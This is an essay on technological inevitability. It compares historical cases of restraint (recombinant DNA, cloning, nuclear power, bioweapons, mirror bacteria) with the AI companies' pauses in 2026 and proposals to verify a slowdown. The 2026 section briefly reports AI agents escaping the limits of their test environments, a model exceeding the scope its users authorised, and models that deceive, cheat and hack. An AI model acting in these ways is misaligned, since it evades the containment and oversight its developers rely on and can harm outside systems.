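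Critics also sometimes attribute claims of inevitability to people who don't make them. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that people who warn of human extinction present AI's path as predetermined. But the text they analyse, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. The institute predicts what will happen if someone builds superintelligence, but it clearly doesn't think that building it is inevitable.

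### "If I don't, someone else will"

Even if somebody is bound to build AGI, it doesn't follow that the result will be good. Keller Scholl, who considers himself a determinist, makes this point against Mechanize in *Water Above the Ocean*. He thinks the way a society produces things largely shapes its politics, and he worries about AI because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well. Drago reports that Barnett expressed a related worry earlier in 2025, guessing there was a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within twenty years. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, welfare payments or charity.

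Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that must reach the valley floor. Scholl replies that a lot of the world's water sits in lakes and glaciers, some of it frozen for over a million years. He also argues that the route matters even when the destination is fixed. He thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands.

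Mechanize's founders write that the real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to bring it about, so they aren't claiming that their work makes no difference. Drago objects that people who think their cause is inevitable have no need to work for it, but they may reasonably want it sooner. Anyone who does has to justify hastening it. The founders' justification is that automation will bring great wealth and medical cures. If this argument succeeds, it defends their work without any appeal to inevitability, which wouldn't excuse hurrying if the argument failed.

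About 60 million people die each year. If full automation would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would result in roughly 30 million more deaths. That is about 0.4% of the world's population, so even counting only people alive now, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. Scholl accepts that delay can lead to deaths, and wants life-saving technologies such as self-driving cars to spread faster. He disagrees with Mechanize about whether society needs the extra time to prepare, and thinks its founders should argue that point instead of acting like "innocent agents of gravity".

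Lovely describes a different defence, common inside AI companies, that someone less responsible will build AGI if they don't. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will get the job and work faster. Williams thought that moral theories which consider only consequences imply that George should accept, and that they overlook his special responsibility for his own actions.

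Someone who rejects Williams's view and considers only consequences still has to check whether AI companies are in George's position. George fills an existing vacancy, so by taking the job he slows the work down. A new AI company brings in more money and talent and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. It could do good overall by being more careful than they are, but only if the extra care outweighs the time everyone loses. There is also a problem if five companies use the same excuse. Each may be right that the other four would continue without it, but if all five stopped, there might be nobody left to do the work.

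An individual engineer can usefully ask how much sooner the work will get done if she joins an AI company. Drago thinks the difference could be significant, because few people can advance the state of the art, and Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than a billion dollars. An engineer's refusal to join may matter less as AI systems lead more of the companies' research.

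## Technologies that were slowed or abandoned

Whole professions and countries have sometimes refused to develop a technology. If people have given up technologies that were feasible and attractive, then not every such technology is bound to arrive. Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the world "barely pursues any technologies". This is partly because most possible machines are useless, but she also lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

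### What counts as a resisted temptation

An example like this proves little unless someone wanted the technology and could have had it. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from Grace's organisation AI Impacts, applies a stricter test. A case qualifies if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a feasible technology but held back because the harms would mostly fall on others. A company that drops a product because it would lose money doesn't qualify. The condition about harm to others matters for AI because a company that builds a dangerous system collects the profits while everyone shares the risk.

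AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven plausible cases that the organisation has not investigated, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. AI Impacts has investigated only three: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. It estimates that challenge trials would have saved between 100,000 and a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

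### Seven months without certain experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg combined bacterial genes with DNA from a monkey virus that carried tumour genes. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague warned him that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't rule out the danger, so he held off.

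In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking other scientists to join them in holding off. *Trust in Science* explains that they wanted to halt two kinds of experiment: putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into DNA that copies itself, and putting DNA from animal viruses into such DNA. Many scientists protested, but *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that the moratorium was "universally observed". It ended after seven months, in February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the final version of those rules in July 1976.

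Under the rules, precautions ranged from ordinary laboratory practice for the least risky experiments to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out for the most dangerous. For some experiments, researchers had to use weakened bacteria, of which about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding money. Companies that took no NIH money complied voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025).

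Scientists did have something to lose. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who complained at an earlier meeting that precautions would slow the search for cancer treatments and said "it behooves us to accept some risk". Money was also at stake, since Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium.

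The fears were greatly exaggerated, and the NIH relaxed its rules as the evidence came in. The case shows that rival scientists can all pause their work without a law or a treaty, but not that they would give up a valuable technology, since almost nobody at Asilomar wanted to. Berg doubted that the method would work on later controversies, where people have money at stake or deep ethical disagreements. In 1974 the scientists raised the alarm themselves, and they settled the matter before opponents could organise.

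### Cloned and edited children

Karpf recalls in *the myth of technological inevitability* that the physicist Richard Seed said of human cloning in 1998, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Scientists in Edinburgh had cloned Dolly the sheep two years earlier, and President Clinton had responded by stopping federal funding for human cloning. Many countries then banned it. The United States never passed a federal ban, but nearly thirty years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned child anywhere.

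Lovely wrote in The Guardian in 2025 that human cloning had been technically possible for over a decade. That is probably true, but cloning animals has had a high failure rate. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, 79 embryos from fetal cells produced two healthy animals. Anyone who tried the same with people would have to expect many miscarriages and perhaps some very sick children. Few people want a baby who resembles a particular person enough to accept those risks.

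Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit, could remove a disease from a family for good. In 2015, scientists discussed the risks, published a call for restraint and held a conference, much as they had in the 1970s. But this time someone ignored the call. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

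His case can support either side. A voluntary norm couldn't stop one determined researcher with modest resources. But editing didn't spread after he showed it could be done, and in 2025 Lovely still called him the only scientist to have genetically engineered humans. A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited the practice, and none expressly allowed it.

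This restraint is now under more pressure. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe, while several gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have embryos tested and choose a healthy one, which reduces the medical need for editing. Demand could grow a lot if editing became safe enough to protect children against common diseases, or to make them taller or cleverer.

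### American nuclear power

In the early 1970s the US government expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it ended up with a little over 100. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), the country has completed only two reactors started after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

Local protesters got a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in California cancelled in the early 1960s, and similar campaigns grew into national organisations. These organisations never defeated nuclear power in national politics, and no law ended reactor construction, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

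AI Impacts estimates what the country gave up. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. Construction accounts for about 80% of the price of nuclear electricity, so at Korean costs a price of $150 per megawatt-hour would fall to about $60, perhaps $20 less than coal. Moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear power would then save

4 billion MWh × 20% × $20 = $16 billion a year

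and would prevent roughly 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. But gas has replaced much of America's coal since 2010. Compared with gas, nuclear power would save hardly any money, and about 2,000 lives.

Whether this was restraint is debatable. An electricity company that cancels a reactor because of the cost isn't resisting the technology, and AI Impacts doesn't know whether regulators meant to stop construction or just had no reason to keep it affordable. Germany is a clearer case, because its government decided after the 2011 Fukushima accident to close all the country's reactors. The last closed in April 2023. By one estimate, closing the first half cost over $3 billion and caused 1,100 deaths a year, for a benefit of about $0.2 billion.

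American restraint on nuclear power is weakening now that AI companies need electricity. The Carnegie Endowment names their demand as one of the main drivers of renewed interest in nuclear power. Over half of Americans now want to expand it. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that the rush to build plants for AI raises serious safety concerns. The restraint had lasted more than forty years before this demand arose, although a determinist could fairly say that it lasted only until someone wanted the power badly enough.

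### Biological weapons and the treaty-breaker

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, came into force in March 1975 and now has 188 member states. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since then.

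The ban on biological weapons has a good record on use but not on development. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when senior scientists defected, starting in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The treaty has no inspection system, and a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory.

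The United States gave up its biological weapons, while the Soviet Union secretly built more even though its leaders had the same reasons to stop. Both countries had nuclear weapons, so neither needed biological weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little military value for a nuclear power and might help poorer countries catch up.

### Stopping before anyone can start: mirror bacteria

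Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a cell, allowing it to spread through people, animals and plants. The group, which included some who had been working towards mirror cells, asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe.

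Scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. It is hard to decide where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make these molecules much easier to produce, but it would also be a big step towards a whole mirror cell.

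The researchers who made the call thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Restraint at this stage requires little sacrifice, because no company is selling a product and no government depends on one. The case is also weak evidence so far, because nobody has yet turned down a mirror bacterium they could have built.

### Copper needles and English sawmills

Many other cases are obscure because nothing came of them. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, surveys them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States gave up Project Westford, a plan to protect its radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would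 have scattered radioactive material.

Some of Maas's cases are not restraint in AI Impacts' sense. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, which shows that progress can be slow but not that anyone resisted it. Maas also says electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers considered petrol engines more masculine, though poor batteries seem a likelier reason. He acknowledges that motives are hard to separate, and finds real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only "a few cases". In others, officials quarrelled or simply thought the technology wouldn't work.

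### The cases compared

"Diversion" in the table means that people met the same need with a different technology. The entries are rough judgements, and the AI entries are the most open to dispute.

| Case | Incentive | Substitutes | Capable actors | Detecting a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Strong for science, with profits some years off | Few | Dozens of laboratories | Fairly easy, through grants and publications | Delay of months |
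| Human cloning | Weak | Other fertility treatment, adoption | Many laboratories, if they accepted the failures | Hard before a birth | Abandonment so far |
| Heritable editing | Modest but growing | Embryo testing, for most couples | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | Delay, with one known breach |
| US nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year | Coal, gas, later renewables | Dozens of companies | Very easy | Diversion |
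| Biological weapons | Disputed | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Dozens of states | Very hard | Abandonment by some, secret growth elsewhere |
| Mirror bacteria | Weak so far | Making mirror molecules chemically | None yet | Hard | Abandonment before it was feasible |
| Advanced AI | Very strong | Less capable AI, for some purposes | A handful of companies at the front | Easy for huge data centres, hard for research | Undecided |

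### Did every success have a substitute?

A determinist can accept all of these cases and reply that people gave up only technologies they could easily do without, as Barnett and colleagues argue about nuclear power and cloning.

The reply explains cloning and mirror bacteria well, because the incentive to pursue them was weak. It explains heritable editing fairly well, though that case isn't over. It doesn't explain the recombinant-DNA moratorium, because the banned experiments had few substitutes and were obviously promising. But that moratorium lasted only seven months, and determinists have always allowed for delays.

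The availability of substitutes only partly explains the choices countries made about nuclear power. Americans could refuse it because they had coal, but France also had other ways to make electricity and chose to get about 70% of it from reactors. Two governments also made opposite choices about biological weapons, though they had similar alternatives. So even if the determinist is right that substitutes make restraint possible, whether a country exercises it still depends on politics.

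Barnett and colleagues propose nuclear weapons as the "true test", because nothing else is remotely as powerful. The record is more mixed than they suggest. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and most ended without a bomb. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six and then dismantled them.

A determinist can answer that many of the countries that stopped, such as West Germany and South Korea, relied on American protection instead. This is largely true, but it means an ally's promise counts as a substitute, and governments can create such substitutes by negotiating. If countries held back from AI because a treaty guaranteed them a share of its benefits and some protection from their rivals, the determinist would have to call the treaty a substitute as well.

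Nuclear weapons still support the narrower claim that one developer is enough for a technology to arrive. The United States bombed Hiroshima, and other countries' later decisions not to build the bomb made no difference to the people there. A single developer could also be enough to bring about AGI, so the long list of countries without nuclear weapons is weaker evidence that AGI can be prevented than it seems.

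Barnett and colleagues also list failed attempts to restrain technologies. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption by treating it as a munition, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The software and the designs were both easy to copy, unlike a nuclear power station.

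The substitutes reply would be more convincing if its defenders used it to make predictions, for example about heritable editing. If heritable editing becomes safe and gives children a large advantage that embryo testing can't match, the reply implies that some country will soon allow it and others will follow. If most countries still don't allow it after twenty years, the prediction will have failed.

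### Where AI falls

The incentive to build AI is stronger than the incentive for anything else in the table, and the rewards come sooner. A comment on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, which makes regulation harder to pass than it was for nuclear power. Grace would dispute how strong the incentive is for the most dangerous systems. If a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its makers, it is worthless to them, and understanding this would be enough to make them stop. But the people racing to build it mostly think it could go well, so for now they still have an incentive to continue.

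Mechanize and its critics disagree about whether there are substitutes for more advanced AI. Existing AI can help to design drugs and write software, so a society that stopped there would still get many of the benefits. But a government that fears a rival will have large numbers of AI researchers may have no substitute for having them too, except an agreement that neither side will.

AI looks easier to restrain in that only a handful of companies lead the field. Until training gets much cheaper, their data centres are also far easier to find than a germ laboratory, though inspectors would struggle to detect a few researchers improving an algorithm.

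Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology required a long and uncertain effort with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public found the idea repugnant. He thinks AI mostly lacks these features. Language models bring in billions of dollars at every stage, and no single institution controls AI development. Public opinion may be the most likely of the three to change, since polls find that most people oppose building machines smarter than humans.

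Recombinant DNA is the closest match to AI in terms of incentives and substitutes, and scientists stopped that work only for months. This precedent is discouraging for a permanent ban, but not for a pause. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any temporary delay as worthless.

### The trouble with a list of successes

All these cases are on the list because someone held back, or tried to, so they can disprove the claim that restraint never works but can't show how often it works. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need checking. If all 160 were genuine, restraint would have succeeded 80% of the time if people had tried it on 200 technologies, but only about 3% of the time if they had tried it on 5,000. Nobody has counted the attempts. Barnett and colleagues' list of failures has the same problem, because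 they chose cases where restraint failed.

For the same reason, the list can't show what makes restraint succeed. Suppose nine in ten abandoned technologies had a good substitute, but so did nine in ten of the technologies that people went ahead with. Then substitutes wouldn't explain why some technologies were abandoned, and the evidence wouldn't support the determinist's reply.

Maas argues that historians undercount cases of restraint because weapons that nobody built end up as footnotes, and later writers assume they would never have worked. His later essay, *No True Scotland*, warns against dismissing cases that don't fit a theory until the theory becomes impossible to refute. He is right that historians overlook successful restraint, but people also forget failed attempts, such as campaigns against technologies that everyone now uses.

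A fairer study would start with the technologies that people in, say, 1970 considered both tempting and dangerous, and follow each one to the present. The list would include recombinant DNA, nuclear power and biological weapons, along with others whose dangers people argued about then and have since forgotten.

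## Attempts to slow AI development in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies held back some of their work, although no law required it. Most of these pauses followed incidents in which AI agents got past the limits on their test environments and reached outside computer systems.

### What the companies held back

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

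On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold after that, and that the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. Extra monitoring alone increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety work. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

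Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks in the summer of 2026. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He added that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down, so a rival could still overtake.

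OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September it began to halt training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it tightened security. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

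Over the same period, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI had released a replacement, Astra 6.2, by 26 November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

In the latest delay, Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei, the company's CEO, said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it, and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended.

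| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Claude Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models due for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
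| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; a later version came out within two months of the planned date |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Readers cannot verify most of this table. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

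Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something. But Anthropic kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more in November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

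### Calls to slow down

An earlier open letter, published in March 2023 by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company stopped. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers would have something to study during a slowdown.

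"Pacing the frontier", the phrase he took up in September 2026, is also the name of an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. Amodei uses it for a slower rate of improvement that gives companies time to make each model safe and lets outsiders confirm that they have. He proposed three steps:

1. (Evaluators) Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks.
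2. (Democracies) Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. (The world) Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and gave Meta's own delay as an example of what a company could do by itself.

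On 30 November Amodei and Altman both went further. Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and his 60-to-90-day wait before companies use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, with an exemption for safety and security research. He wants states to be able to set stricter rules than the federal law.

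In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety measures improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they complained that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and said OpenAI's September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

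OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about ten, and better models have lower scores. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that improves steadily. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss some gains in capability, since reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

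Some of the people who most want a slowdown were unimpressed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but objects to the strategy behind it, in which Anthropic tries to lead the field so that other companies will copy its safety practices. He thinks this also encourages them to copy its race to superintelligence, and that the practices are still nowhere near good enough.

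Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how to slow AI development. Amodei would block models that pass a capability threshold unless their safeguards have improved to match. Deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient takes judgement, and Lifland expects people to dispute these decisions whoever makes them, because risk assessment is still crude. He would rather cap the amount of computing that companies can use for AI research, which inspectors could measure.

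### What governments did

President Trump opposed anything that might slow American companies. In late September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports a similar promise a few days later.

He did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not limit the speed of AI development. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards outside evaluation across the industry.

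Four days earlier, after Trump met President Xi, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios's *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports. China described the talks only as an AI dialogue. Governments that tell each other about accidents are better placed to negotiate a slowdown later, but neither country has offered to slow down.

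American policy may change in January, when a new Congress convenes. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington shifts. Any bill would still need the signature of a president who has ruled out slowing AI development, or enough votes to override his veto.

### How much time a pause buys

The table is based on a scenario in which the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, close to METR's recent measurements, and all work on AI stops for a while. It shows the length of task the best model could handle on the day it would otherwise have reached 16 hours.

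| Length of a complete stop | Doublings lost | Time horizon on that day |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.09 | 15 hours |
| Two weeks | 0.12, about an eighth | 14.8 hours |
| Six weeks | 0.35 | 12.6 hours |
| 90 days | 0.74 | 9.6 hours |
| One year | 3 | 2 hours |

A year is a long time at this pace, but two weeks is too short to detect on METR's chart because the confidence intervals are so wide.

These figures also overstate the effect of the 2026 pauses, because no company stopped all its work. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the training run starts late but produces a better model than it would have in November.

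By contrast, a 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if it applied throughout. The shorter wait has the larger effect because it applies to every new model and slows the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

Competition also limits how much a pause by one company can slow AI development. If the leading company pauses for P months while a rival L months behind continues at its usual speed, the frontier, meaning the best model that anyone has, is delayed by P or L months, whichever is smaller. With a rival four months behind, a two-week pause delays the frontier by two weeks. A one-year pause delays it by only four months, or one doubling, and leaves the former leader eight months behind its rival.

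Anthropic's February policy makes a pause depend on having a lead. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the reasoning with a hypothetical in which Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic finishes first and a 60% chance if someone else does. If a pause would raise that 80% to 85%, it is worth it only while the risk of losing first place stays below 20%. A company with a comfortable lead can easily keep the risk that low during a six-week pause, but one that is level with its rivals probably can't.

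In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Those gaps limit what each kind of slowdown can achieve if everyone outside it continues.

| Who slows down | Who carries on | Longest delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| One company | An equally advanced rival | None |
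| One company | A rival four months behind | Four months |
| All the leading American companies | Chinese developers | 6 to 12 months at most, on Amodei's figures |
| Everyone | Nobody | As long as the agreement lasts |

The third row casts doubt on Amodei's hope of gaining "an extra year or two". By his own figures, an American slowdown would rarely gain even one year unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. He wants export controls on chips partly to keep China behind. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, and concludes that it probably needs an international deal. That conclusion is hard to dispute if he is right about the number of years.

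### How far behind open models are

The ceiling may be lower than Amodei's figures suggest because of open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run and modify. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models had trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, were about six months behind. If the lag is three months, a pause by every closed developer would delay the frontier by less than one doubling.

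More recent scores show a clear gap between open models and the leading model, but do not measure it in months. In September Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, said its new open model had scored 46 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of other open models. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58.

If the leaders paused, the followers would probably slow down too, because they would have nothing new to copy. Some of them train their models on the answers of better ones, a technique called distillation, and they all read the leaders' published research. In that case, a pause could last longer than the lag implies before the followers caught up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI have already made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result. If so, the leaders can pause for longer now than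 they could a year ago before the followers catch up.

A pause can't affect open models that already exist, because no government can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

### Chips as a way to check

A joint slowdown would gain the most time, but each side would need to know that the other was complying. AI is easier to check than most technologies because it depends on equipment that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest features. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and then account for them in data centres.

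Large sites are also hard to hide because they use so much power. If each chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 125,000 American homes.

It is harder to find out what the chips are being used for. A data centre used to answer customers' questions by day could be used to train a new model by night, and it would look much the same from outside. Today a company can restart training and tell the public three weeks later. Checking compliance with Lifland's cap on research computing would therefore require someone inside the company, or records from the chips, to show which work was research. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's first step could do this, and he calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace.

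Chips also offer a way to enforce an agreement, since a country that breaks it could lose its chip supply. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. The original 2025 version of one of them, the Chip Security Act, would have required exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

The United States' threat to withhold chips works only while other countries need them. Export controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, the United States loses both the threat and an easy way to count chips. A deal that relies on chips is therefore easier to reach now than it will be in ten years. It would also have to cover research, or better algorithms would gradually undermine it.

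### Do the pauses refute inevitability?

The events of 2026 are good evidence for the view that people can choose how fast to develop AI. If competition compelled every company to go as fast as it could, none would have stopped, but some did, despite enormous incentives to continue and close rivals who might overtake them. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. OpenAI gave up a planned release.

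A determinist can reply that competition explains why the pauses are so short. OpenAI's pauses in training lasted days or weeks, and Anthropic's delay is planned to last about six weeks. None was long enough for a rival several months behind to take the lead. The one formal promise to stop regardless of competitors was dropped in February. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down more than most heads of AI companies do, calls a full pause infeasible.

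The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and lost customers, and one whose weights are stolen loses its most valuable property. Under the stricter test of restraint, which counts only pauses that prevent harm mostly to others, some of these pauses look more like ordinary prudence.

The determinist has the better explanation of what has happened so far. But the events of 2026 don't test the determinist's main claim, that nobody will hold back if it means falling behind, because no company has yet had to make that choice in public. These events also give little support to any claim about a date. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast could still come true if every delay in the first table of this section were many times longer, but not if the United States and China began a two-year agreement in 2027 that covered research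 as well as training.

Anthropic has said that its next model needs to meet a higher standard of security and alignment before pretraining starts. If the work to meet that standard isn't finished by January and OpenAI or Google has released a better model by then, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep waiting.
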